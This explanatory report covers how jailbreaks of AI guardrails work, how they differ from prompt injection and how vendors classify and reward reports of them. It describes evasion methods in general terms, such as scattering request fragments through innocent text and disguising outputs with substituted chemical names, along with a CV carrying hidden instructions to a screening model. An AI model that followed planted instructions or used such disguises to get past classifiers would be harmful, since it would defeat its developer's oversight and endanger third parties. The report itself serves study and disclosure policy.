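# How jailbreaks of AI guardrails are disclosed, classified and fixed

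## Guardrails, jailbreaks and the reporting of software flaws

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its guardrails. Guardrails are the measures a developer uses to stop its model from giving outputs or taking actions the developer forbids, such as writing ransomware or explaining how to make a chemical weapon. Some people who find jailbreaks report them to the developer, others post them online, and neither companies nor governments have settled how to rank or handle the findings. The lack of an agreed approach had consequences in June 2026, when the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 three days after the AI company Anthropic released it. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past the model's guardrails. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time,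 so it shut the model off for everyone until 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

The companies that train AI models build the guardrails. The practices for reporting jailbreaks come from software security, where outsiders have looked for flaws in other people's products for decades. Much of the argument about jailbreaks is over how well those practices suit AI.

### One request and four layers

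Developers stack guardrails because they expect each one to fail sometimes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence in depth, which means combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. The usual illustration is a row of Swiss cheese slices, an image that Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* takes from the same project. Every slice has holes, and an attack succeeds only where the holes line up.

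Anthropic names four layers of safeguards for Fable 5: access controls, classifiers, safety training and offline monitoring. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a similar stack. Its *Path to Astra* lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection with "threat disruption". Anthropic prohibits using Fable 5 to write ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and holds them for payment, and wants such requests blocked whoever makes them.

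Access controls determine which model a user can reach, so they apply before the user types anything. Anthropic's Mythos 5 runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gives it only to a small set of partners who do defensive security work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI would similarly give only a small group of testers the strongest cybersecurity features of its model Astra. A jailbreak can't give an ordinary customer access to Mythos 5, but it can make the restriction less effective. Because the two Anthropic products share a model, a user who defeats Fable 5's other guardrails gets some of the capabilities that the access control was meant to withhold.

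The next layer is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those that look harmful. It stops a plain request for ransomware, and Fable 5 then notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic deliberately has the classifier block some probably harmless requests as well, known as the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the company's admission at launch that some legitimate scientific and security work could also go to Opus 4.8. A jailbreak at this layer disguises a request so that the classifier lets it through but the model can still understand it, for instance by scattering pieces of the request through a long, innocent-looking text.

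A request that passes the classifier reaches the model, which developers have trained both to be helpful and follow instructions and to decline certain requests. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes jailbreaks as attempts to exploit the gap between those two aims. Two families of technique are role-play and gradual escalation over several exchanges, which both make a forbidden request look like one the model should help with.

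If the model starts to write the program, a classifier on the output can stop it partway. Anthropic researchers paired input and output classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) showed how attackers had got round the pair. They told the model to disguise its answer, for example by swapping the names of dangerous chemicals for harmless words, so that a classifier checking only the answer would miss the harm. The fix was an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request that produced it. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The second rate is about half the first, although 2 vulnerabilities are too few for a reliable comparison.

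Cunningham and colleagues propose a version for everyday use that first checks the model's internal signals, which takes little compute, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so the results may not hold for ransomware. Cunningham and colleagues all work at Anthropic. They also report that expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

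Jailbreaks that get past a guardrail can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly. When they wrapped the same questions in two disguises that attackers use, accuracy fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. They were more worried by the difference between the disguises than reassured by the drop, because it suggests that a patient attacker can find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

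The last layer, monitoring, works after the user has the answer. Anthropic keeps the traffic of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. The stated purpose is to catch new jailbreaks and abuse spread over many requests. Monitoring can't take back ransomware the model has already written, but it can show the company which technique worked. A jailbreaker who wants to keep a technique working therefore tries to make each request look ordinary.

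### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules, with prompt injection, in which an outsider attacks the user by hiding instructions in content the model reads. The user may never notice a prompt injection.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the standard example of prompt injection. A recruiter asks a model to score job applications. One applicant has used invisible text in a CV to instruct the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. The recruiter has not broken any rules or tried to get forbidden output.

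Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, draws the line a little differently. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using his term for jailbreaks. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, on maxime.sh, reproduces his definition, in which prompt injection requires an application that combines its developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters of the model itself. His test is based on how the prompt is put together and the other on who gets hurt, but they agree on most cases. Official usage is looser, and *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes a passage from the NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that lists jailbreaking and indirect prompt injection side by side as ways to bypass safeguards.

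Who gets hurt by a flaw matters a good deal for reporting. The recruiter wants the flaw fixed and would welcome a report of it, but the user who wanted ransomware would not.

### How software security came to handle flaws

Somebody outside a software company may find a flaw that would let a thief into its customers' computers. Advocates of full disclosure say the finder should publish at once, because customers can then protect themselves and the vendor has to act. Vendors tended to prefer secrecy, with a private report and a fix in their own time, because publishing a flaw helps attackers. Publication does expose every customer until a fix exists, but secrecy lets a vendor put off fixing a flaw that criminals may find by themselves.

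The dispute between researchers and vendors led to coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first, waits a limited time for a fix, and then publishes. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) calls this a "hard-won compromise" after a long tug-of-war. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both work in AI safety research and want AI companies to adopt the same practice, so they write this history as advocates. By their account, the waiting period, or embargo, traditionally lasted a few months, during which the finder could still privately warn other affected parties. The compromise works because the embargo ends, so the vendor has time to fix the flaw but can't suppress the finding.

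These arrangements need a broker, especially when one flaw affects many companies' products. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has filled this role since 1988. It receives reports, negotiates fixes with the affected vendors, helps set the embargo and publishes an advisory when the fix is out. It also wrote a guide to coordinated disclosure that the security community has widely adopted, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

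Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each flaw an identifier made of a year and a number, such as CVE-2023-29374, so that brokers and vendors know they are talking about the same flaw. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities issue the identifiers, each within its own field, and MITRE, an American non-profit, handles disputes among them. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, so that a company with many open flaws can decide which to fix first.

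Software vendors also offer money and legal protection to people who report flaws. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope. Longpre and colleagues report that thousands of organisations now run bounty or disclosure programmes, with millions of researchers taking part. But testing someone else's system can breach its terms of service or the law, even when the tester means well. Vendors therefore offer safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes, wants AI companies to make the same kind of exception because it says broad readings of their terms of service deter people from looking for flaws.

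There is decent evidence that the system works, including studies cited by Longpre and colleagues in which disclosure by outsiders improved security in several industries and greatly sped up the release of patches. Governments have since made parts of the system compulsory. US civilian agencies and federal IT contractors must have a disclosure policy, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts a similar duty on software manufacturers. But the system still depends on good faith. An independent researcher recently published six flaws in Microsoft products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave treat as a warning to vendors who make legal threats or go back on commitments.

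### Why the practice does not transfer easily

Treating jailbreaks like software flaws has official support. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI) set out the idea in *From bugs to bypasses*, where they cautiously welcomed the first bounties for defeating guardrails. As Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported, the two agencies also warned that sorting the incoming reports could take a lot of work, and they left open how to judge severity when nobody knows where a model is in use. Severity depends on how the model is used because a jailbroken agent with access to a company's files and tools can act on them, while a jailbroken chatbot produces text.

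Jailbreak reports are harder to reproduce than reports of conventional software flaws. A conventional exploit tends to work or fail in the same way on every machine with the same software, but a language model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. A triage team that tries a reported jailbreak five times without success therefore hasn't shown that the report is wrong. Longpre and colleagues describe this more formally as a lack of distinct exploited and non-exploited states. Most people also reach these models over the internet, where the vendor can change the version without any visible sign, so a finder may be unable to show a week later that the flaw ever existed.

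techUK (2025), a trade body for British technology companies, contrasts AI systems with traditional software, whose static lines of code make bugs fairly simple to record. A model's behaviour comes from training, so no engineer can point to the faulty line. David C's comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection shows why such flaws are also hard to fix. In SQL injection, somebody types a database command into an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats what a visitor types as a command. A language model can't enforce such a boundary, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text from which it predicts the next piece. He concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and that designers should limit what a fooled model is able to do. His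 argument concerns prompt injection, but a guardrail that relies on training has the same weakness because it also lacks a hard boundary.

Fixes are therefore partial. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company also thinks that making any model fully robust is probably impossible. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried a hundred times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This is an illustration rather than an estimate for Fable 5, because real attempts aren't independent and a hundred of them would be conspicuous to anyone monitoring the account. Anthropic also says that what gets through is too limited to help an attacker.

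Willison (2025) argues in *Prompt injection* that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security. He cites an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and adjusted their attacks as they went. They beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Willison's standard suits prompt injection best, because one successful attack can empty someone's mailbox. It may be too strict for jailbreaks, because a guardrail that makes misuse slow, costly and visible is still useful even if it sometimes fails.

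The biggest difference between jailbreaks and software flaws is probably who the attacker is. Software disclosure relies on a shared interest, since the vendor, finder and customer all want to keep attackers out, and the customer gladly installs the patch. With a jailbreak, the "attacker" is often the paying customer, and the people the guardrail protects aren't part of the transaction. Some of these customers have legitimate reasons for their requests. Security professionals develop exploits and break into systems with permission, and Anthropic concedes that only context (who is doing the work, and under what authority) separates their requests from a criminal's. A classifier mostly lacks that context. When Anthropic repaired Fable 5, the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, including those of customers who had never tried a jailbreak.

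## Whether a jailbreak counts as a security vulnerability

Several vendors say that a jailbreak isn't a security vulnerability, since the person who jailbreaks a model is usually one of the vendor's own customers. The label often determines which team reads a report and whether the finder is paid.

### The usual definition

Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, uses a fairly standard definition in which a weakness in an AI system is a vulnerability if exploiting it can harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. Confidentiality means only the right people can read the data. Integrity means nobody can alter the data or the system without permission, and availability means the system keeps running.

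A jailbreak easily meets half of this definition. The guardrail should have stopped the request and didn't, and anyone who knows the technique can use it again, at least some of the time. The harm is harder to fit to the definition, because a user who talks a chatbot into writing ransomware hasn't read anybody's files, altered the vendor's data or taken the service offline. Red Hat accordingly files harmful output under "AI safety" and doesn't class safety issues as security vulnerabilities.

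One argument for counting a jailbreak as a vulnerability is that it violates the system's integrity. Broadly defined, a system has integrity when it does only what its owner permits, and a jailbreak makes it do something else. This argument is most convincing where the guardrail also serves as an access control, as when a Fable 5 customer uses a jailbreak to reach capabilities that Anthropic reserves for Mythos 5. In ordinary software, security staff would call that privilege escalation, meaning that a user gains powers the system never granted. But the broad definition covers too much. Someone who gets a shop's customer-service chatbot to write a sonnet has also made it do something its owner forbids, and few people would want a security team to spend time on that.

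### Google's reasons for leaving jailbreaks out

Google has explained its position in more detail than most vendors. In October 2023 it extended its bug bounty program to generative AI and published a table of what it would accept. Google excluded jailbreaks, which it described as producing forbidden, misleading or false content "in your own session". It also excluded anything harmful that people can already do with other tools, such as getting an answer that is already online. It accepted prompt injections that are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account.

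A year later, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave three reasons for the exclusion. Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. They are hard to tell apart, which is a problem for a programme that pays only the first person to report a flaw. A model may also have an infinite number of them, so a complete fix may be impossible.

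Google kept the exclusion in October 2025, when it gave AI flaws their own reward programme. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google would pay for attacks such as those that alter a victim's account or leak sensitive data, but not for jailbreaks. Google said a reward programme wasn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), both security executives at Google, want people to report such issues through the feedback function inside each product. They say the function records details the safety teams need for diagnosis, such as the model version, and that the remedy is long-term safety training across the whole model.

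A jailbreak usually stays within one session, but it can harm others outside it, for example by helping someone write ransomware that encrypts a hospital's files. Google already pays for reports of some misuse that harms third parties. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* cover what it calls abuse risks, which arise when a product lacks guardrails to keep people from misusing its features. One example is a technique for flooding Google Maps with fake reviews that Google's systems fail to catch. The attacker doesn't need to break into anyone's account, and the victims are the businesses and the people who rely on the ratings. Jailbreaks fit that description fairly well, but the same rules exclude them.

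Jailbreaks still differ from fake reviews, which do their damage as soon as they appear. A chatbot's answer does none until somebody acts on it, and that person may lack the skill or the will. Google's exclusion of harm that other tools already allow is also reasonable, because a jailbreak that yields only chemistry found in a library book adds little danger. But it justifies rejecting only weak findings, rather than the whole category of jailbreaks.

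Reports are also hard to assess. Google's staff sometimes couldn't reproduce the behaviour even from a well-written report with a clear video. They couldn't tell whether the report was wrong, whether they were making a mistake, or whether the model misbehaved about once in a hundred attempts. In that last case, if the attempts were independent, they would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). A script can easily make that many attempts, so this is inconvenient but doesn't prevent assessment. Google says the problem affects generative AI reports in general, including reports of prompt injection, which it accepted. In the first year, it received more than 140 reports on these products, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, close to the rate for its other programmes.

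Duplicates are a more serious problem for a company that pays for each finding. If two people submit different wordings of the same role-play trick, a reward panel has to decide whether it has received one jailbreak or two. The workload has grown since Google first raised this problem. Google's *Expanding Transparency* puts the number of duplicate reports at 15 times the 2023 level and connects the increase with researchers' use of AI. That figure covers Google's main bounty programme, so ordinary flaws have the problem too. Google's abuse rules partly address it by letting the panel treat closely related reports as one. They also reward the technique for faking reviews, but not the discovery of one business with fake ratings. A vendor could likewise pay for a jailbreak technique and ignore further examples of it.

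Anthropic also limits which jailbreaks qualify for a bounty. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the bounties of seven developers. It listed Anthropic as paying up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak in a critical, high-risk area. Such jailbreaks are far rarer than ways to get a single bad answer out of a model.

Google is probably right that nobody can block every jailbreak. But David C of the NCSC thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixable either, and Google accepted reports of it when a victim stood to lose something. Some fixes are also fairly quick. Anthropic had its new classifier for Fable 5 ready within weeks. A filter like this doesn't change the underlying model, so Kotsovinos and Flynn have a point that the deeper fix takes longer. But software vendors also block attacks at the network while their engineers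 work on a patch, and they still treat the flaw as a vulnerability.

These replies don't make a jailbreak a vulnerability in Red Hat's sense, but they weaken the case against paying outsiders to report one. Google conceded part of this in the one-year review, where it wrote that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects". It also planned grants for selected researchers to work out how to classify the impact of jailbreaks and recognise duplicates.

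Google's table excludes jailbreaks by name, but another line accepts inputs that reliably cause a "misclassification in a security control" if an attacker can exploit the mistake. Many jailbreaks work by causing such a mistake in a guardrail classifier. Without the exclusion, these jailbreaks could qualify for a reward under that line if the classifier were regarded as a security control.

### Microsoft's separate treatment of content

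Microsoft (2023) published a severity classification for AI flaws to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common framework for discussing impact. It has since revised the document, and the current version treats security flaws and harmful content differently.

The severity rating of a security flaw depends mainly on what an attacker can do to somebody else. Microsoft rates a prompt injection critical if it lets the attacker steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user clicking on anything. If the attack needs a click, the rating drops one step to important. Theft of a confidential model, which harms the company that owns it, is also rated critical.

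Microsoft doesn't rate the severity of harmful content. It decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation, and it considers how detailed the answer is, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model. It lists eleven categories of content, from inappropriate language to CBRN weapons. Content about weapons counts if it includes information not readily available to the public. A broader category for malicious uses covers content or capabilities that greatly reduce the effort, expertise or resources a harmful activity requires. Both tests resemble Google's exclusion of harm that other tools already allow. However, Microsoft uses them to decide which content reports to investigate, while Google sends content reports to the feedback function.

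Microsoft's AI red team, the staff who attack its products to find weaknesses, makes the same division. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the team sorts the results of an attack into security impacts, such as stolen data, and safety impacts, such as hate speech or instructions for self-harm. It looks for both kinds. So Microsoft agrees with Google and Red Hat that harmful content is a different thing from a security flaw, and its security staff handle reports of it anyway. (Child sexual abuse material is an exception, which the security centre says it can't accept and people must report by other means.)

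Under this arrangement, a report of a swear word and a report of a new route to a nerve agent could both come back marked "in scope", with no published rating to prioritize the nerve agent report. Microsoft calls this an emerging area and says it will keep revising the document.

### What 264 vendors do

Most AI companies have published much less on the subject than Google or Microsoft. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which takes its title from Google's abuse rules, examines the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. The final version appeared at USENIX Security in 2026.

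The sample came from product lists by Gartner, a market-research firm, and the search for each company's policy covered its website, bounty platforms and search engines. It found no disclosure channel for 96 companies, or 36%. Another 40% ran bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest offered little more than an email address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies. Companies that provide models did better than the rest, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and 8% lacking a channel.

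The researchers then counted how often policies put each type of AI flaw in or out of scope. These are some of their counts:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

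Eleven mentions of jailbreaking are too few to say much about the industry, but the order of the rows shows a pattern. Vendors nearly always accept flaws that harm them or their customers, and they become less willing as the harm shifts to outsiders or becomes harder to define. Piao and colleagues offer a slightly different reading, in which vendors accept a flaw when the policy describes it by the security goal it violates, and tend to reject it when the policy uses a newer term such as "jailbreak". The two readings are compatible because the traditional security goals mostly protect the vendor and its customers.

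Vendors gave various reasons for excluding AI flaws of any type. Eight said the impact was insufficient or nobody could demonstrate it, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five mentioned reproducibility and four mentioned low risk. Only two said they couldn't patch the flaw, although this reason gets the most attention in the debate.

Piao and colleagues sort all 264 companies in their study into three postures and call 46 of them proactive. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, publish detailed guidance on AI flaws, while 29 only add AI to their existing lists. The other eight keep AI issues out of the formal programme but offer a separate, unpaid channel for them. A vendor can be classed as proactive without accepting jailbreaks, as Google is.

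The 115 silent vendors have policies that don't mention AI. Some still accept reports of AI flaws. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Of the remaining 103, which are classed as "restrictive", 96 have no disclosure channel and only seven had explicitly ruled out AI flaws. Most of the industry has therefore taken no public position on the issue.

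Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with real-world incidents. They began with 1,130 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on the press, and kept the 320 that involved companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these incidents, while 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. This gap doesn't measure the harm from jailbreaks, because a model can give a biased or false answer to an ordinary question, and journalists are more likely to notice that than a quiet theft of data.

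Academics had much the same priorities as vendors. The study's researchers classified 359 papers from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024 (their abstract says 260) and found that more than half concerned technical attacks on models, such as extraction and poisoned training data. This is partly because security conferences attract security papers. Vendors added AI to their policies later than researchers and the press began covering it. About 70% of the AI mentions in policies date from 2023 and 2024, compared with 46% of the papers and 45% of the incidents. The delay was shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection than for older attacks.

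Piao and colleagues couldn't see companies' private bounties or internal testing, and their data stop in August 2025. At that time, OpenAI was one of the eight vendors with a side channel, and it said in its policy that flaws in models weren't standalone vulnerabilities it could fix directly. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that pays for reports of abuse and safety risks even if they don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, so it didn't have to change its definition. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the company's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other.

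Piao and colleagues offer a comparison that favours the older definition. Nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in an abusive letter, so what is new about AI, on this view, is how much harm people expect the vendor to prevent. The comparison works for abusive letters. It works less well for ransomware, because a spell-checker contributes almost nothing to the letter's harm, while a capable model may write the whole program. AI companies have also raised the expectation themselves by presenting their guardrails as protection. (Some users think much of this blocking is censorship, which is a dispute about what guardrails should cover.)

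### Four hard cases

Suppose a user gets a chatbot to tell an offensive joke that its developer forbids. No data is lost, and only the user who asked for the joke has read it. It isn't a vulnerability under Red Hat's definition, and Google would send it to the feedback function. Microsoft might investigate it as hate speech or inappropriate language, without a severity rating. These responses seem about right for the joke, but the technique may matter more than the example. A careful researcher might demonstrate a universal jailbreak with a joke to avoid generating something dangerous. A triage team that closes the report because the output is trivial could miss a technique that also produces weapons instructions.

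A revealed system prompt looks more like a traditional breach. The system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message, and developers often tell the model to keep it secret. If a user extracts it, confidential text has leaked, which fits the wording of Red Hat's definition better than most jailbreaks do. Yet Microsoft says this isn't a vulnerability, and Google accepts it only when the prompt contains sensitive information. Both positions make sense if developers should assume that users will eventually read the prompt. If the prompt contains a password, the leak is serious, but the main mistake was putting the password there. By contrast, Microsoft gives the extraction of another user's confidential input a severity rating of "important".

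A model that gives instructions for a weapon, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, has exposed no customer's data and is running normally, so Red Hat's definition doesn't apply. Google excludes the answer because it is content in the user's own session. Microsoft would investigate if the information weren't readily available to the public, and Anthropic has paid for universal jailbreaks that unlock this kind of material. Calling the answer a breach of confidentiality would stretch the term, since much of what a model knows comes from public text, and the danger may lie in how well it assembles the pieces and corrects a user's mistakes. It is more natural to conclude that a finding can deserve an urgent private report and a quick fix without being a security vulnerability in the usual sense.

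AI agents, which can run commands and use other software, are the most difficult case for anyone who argues that jailbreaks are never security vulnerabilities. If a user jailbreaks an agent and has it break into a stranger's server, the harm to confidentiality and integrity is plain, and no human had to read an answer and decide to act on it. But it is still unclear which component has the vulnerability. The server had a flaw that its owner has to fix, and security staff don't usually call a tool vulnerable because an attacker used it. Google's and Microsoft's rules don't settle the matter either, since they mostly concern attacks on users of the companies' own products, and the server's owner may not be one.

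Email offers a precedent for blaming the service as well. Many early mail servers were open relays, which forwarded messages for anybody, and spammers used them to reach millions of people. The servers' own data was safe and the victims were elsewhere, but administrators came to regard an open relay as a security fault in the server and closed it. A jailbroken agent that runs on its vendor's computers and attacks outsiders at a stranger's request is similar, and the vendor is often the only party who can stop it partway through. This is a good reason to treat this kind of jailbreak as a vulnerability in the vendor's service, even if the same technique in a plain chatbot would be a content issue.

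## Guardrails as censorship and guardrails as security

Whether a jailbreak deserves a private report and a quick fix depends partly on whether the guardrail was worth having. Many users see some guardrails as censorship, because they ask for a villain's dialogue or a protest flyer and get a refusal that doesn't seem to them to protect anyone. Developers and many security researchers see guardrails more as security, like a lock on a door. Both views have serious arguments behind them, though the two sides often have different guardrails in mind.

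### The case that guardrails are censorship

People who hold this view rarely set it out in full. Eric Hartford, in *Uncensored Models*, comes closest. He publishes versions of open models with most of the refusals removed, and he explains why he thinks such "uncensored" models should exist. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, has a milder version that would keep some guardrails and narrow others. The anonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator acts on a more radical one. In May 2024, as VentureBeat reported, he posted a prompt for "liberating" GPT-4o about four hours after OpenAI released it. Put together, the argument runs like this:

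1. Much of what guardrails withhold is available elsewhere.
2. Adults may decide for themselves what to read and write.
3. A few companies and governments set the limits for everybody.
4. Refusals fall mainly on people with legitimate reasons for asking.

The conclusion is that broad guardrails restrict speech for too little benefit, and that people are entitled to models without them.

Vendors already accept much of the argument that guardrails shouldn't block information that is already available. Anthropic doesn't intend Fable 5's classifiers to block discussion of security practices that textbooks and Wikipedia cover, and it thinks the model should be able to find software flaws that many other models can also find. The usual objection is that available information can still be hard to use, for example when the pieces of a dangerous procedure are scattered across forty papers. A critic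 of guardrails can reply that developers should have to show this difficulty for each kind of answer they block, because the danger of the full procedure doesn't justify refusing to repeat an encyclopaedia article. That seems right, but it only supports allowing answers that are already easy to find and use.

Hartford bases the claim about adults on ownership. He argues that a model on his own computer should answer without arguing, just as his toaster toasts when he wants. He adds that being curious about how to build a bomb is completely different from building one. Pliny's motive sounds similar in Global Village Space's second-hand account of his VentureBeat interview, where he objects to being told what he can't do. But most people use chatbots that run on the vendor's computers, and Hartford concedes that it is "unarguably a good thing" for a popular public chatbot to resist dangerous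 questions.

Publishing an uncensored model is harder for him to justify than running one at home, because ownership explains only why he may use it himself. He answers that users are responsible for what they do with the output, just as they are with a knife, a car or a lighter, though cars fit the argument less well because drivers need a licence.

Hartford complains that OpenAI has the power to spread its values to other developers' models. Developers trained many early open models on ChatGPT's answers, including its refusals. He describes OpenAI's values as broadly American, law-abiding and progressive, and wants Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each to have a model of their own. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), all at The Future of Free Speech, provide more systematic evidence from the published rules of eight AI companies. Seven had rules on hate speech, but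 none of the seven stated the legitimate aim behind them. None of the eight disclosed its training data in any useful detail, so an outsider can't tell whether a refusal comes from a safety judgement, a political preference or an accident of training.

Some would object to the word "censorship" here. The political scientists Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, use it for restrictions that a government mandates and companies carry out. By that definition, a company that decides on its own not to write a Facebook post is more like a newspaper rejecting a letter, which the writer can send to another newspaper. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues sent each model the same 64 lawful but controversial requests, and the models accepted between 53% (Alibaba's Qwen3) and 100% (xAI's Grok 4) of them.

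However, switching models is harder than switching newspapers. The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, points out in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* that one model can power a bank's customer-service tool, a coding assistant and a writing app, so a restriction built into it reaches people who don't know which model they're using. Refusals are also hard to monitor. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, observe that outsiders can find and count deleted social media posts, whereas only the user who got a refusal sees it. The philosopher Stephen Downes (2025), in *elder-plinius*, draws on an interview with Pliny to ask whether guardrails censor the people who use AI as well as the AI. The censorship complaint is stronger when made on behalf of users, because it then doesn't depend on whether a model can have a right to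 speak.

The claim that refusals fall on legitimate users follows almost automatically from how rare attackers are. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a classifier blocks 99% of attackers' requests and 1% of everyone else's. In a million requests, it blocks 99 from attackers and about 10,000 from legitimate users, a ratio of roughly a hundred to one. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the share of traffic that Anthropic's newer weapons classifier flagged, the ratio falls to about five to one.

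Pliny's view strengthens the complaint. He says every major model can be jailbroken, according to TWiT's *The Truth About AI Guardrails*, a write-up of a podcast interview with him. If determined attackers always get through, refusals mostly stop people who don't try to get around them. But Liu and colleagues cite research on Chinese internet censorship in which small amounts of extra time and effort keep many people away from forbidden material that a determined reader can still reach. That finding should worry both sides, because a guardrail that can be bypassed can still prevent a lot of casual misuse and can also censor quite effectively.

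Developers can also point to progress. Between February 2024 and September 2025, acceptance of controversial requests in the think tank's tests rose from 36% to 73% for Anthropic's models, from 46% to 91% for Google's and from 71% to 80% for OpenAI's, although the researchers used more prompts the second time. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues conclude that companies can become more open "without compromising safety". Their tests can't support the safety claim because they deliberately left out illegal and dangerous requests.

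### The case that guardrails are security

The security argument also has four premises:

1. Some outputs harm people who never agreed to the risk.
2. A model can supply skill as well as information.
3. A developer answers for what its product does.
4. Openness about a weakness helps only once somebody can fix it.

If these points hold, developers should block the most harmful outputs, and anyone who finds a way past the block should tell the developer before telling the public. In its rules for Fable 5, Anthropic relies on the points about harm and skill. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's case for coordinated disclosure relies on a version of the point about openness.

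If an attacker uses a chatbot's help to hit a hospital with ransomware, the patients whose records are lost never consented to that risk. Most critics of guardrails accept this. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024) wrote that child exploitation material and even existential risks "need to be firmly tackled", and the 2025 study describes safeguards as "natural and necessary". These critics object to how broadly harm can be defined. A post against transgender athletes in women's sport may well hurt people who never consented to it, and under a loose definition so does almost any controversial opinion.

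One way to distinguish censorship from security is the test that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues take from international human rights law. A restriction on speech needs a clear written rule and a legitimate aim, such as the rights of others or national security, and it must be the least intrusive way to achieve that aim. A ban on writing ransomware easily passes this test, but DeepSeek's ban on "offensive" and "vulgar" content doesn't, at least as written. The researchers acknowledge that the test doesn't legally bind private companies.

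Even if all the information is available elsewhere, a reader without the skill to use it can do little damage with it, and a model may supply that skill. Anthropic therefore tries to stop Fable 5 from finding the very complex software flaws that normally only top experts can identify. It also blocks the automatic creation of exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw.

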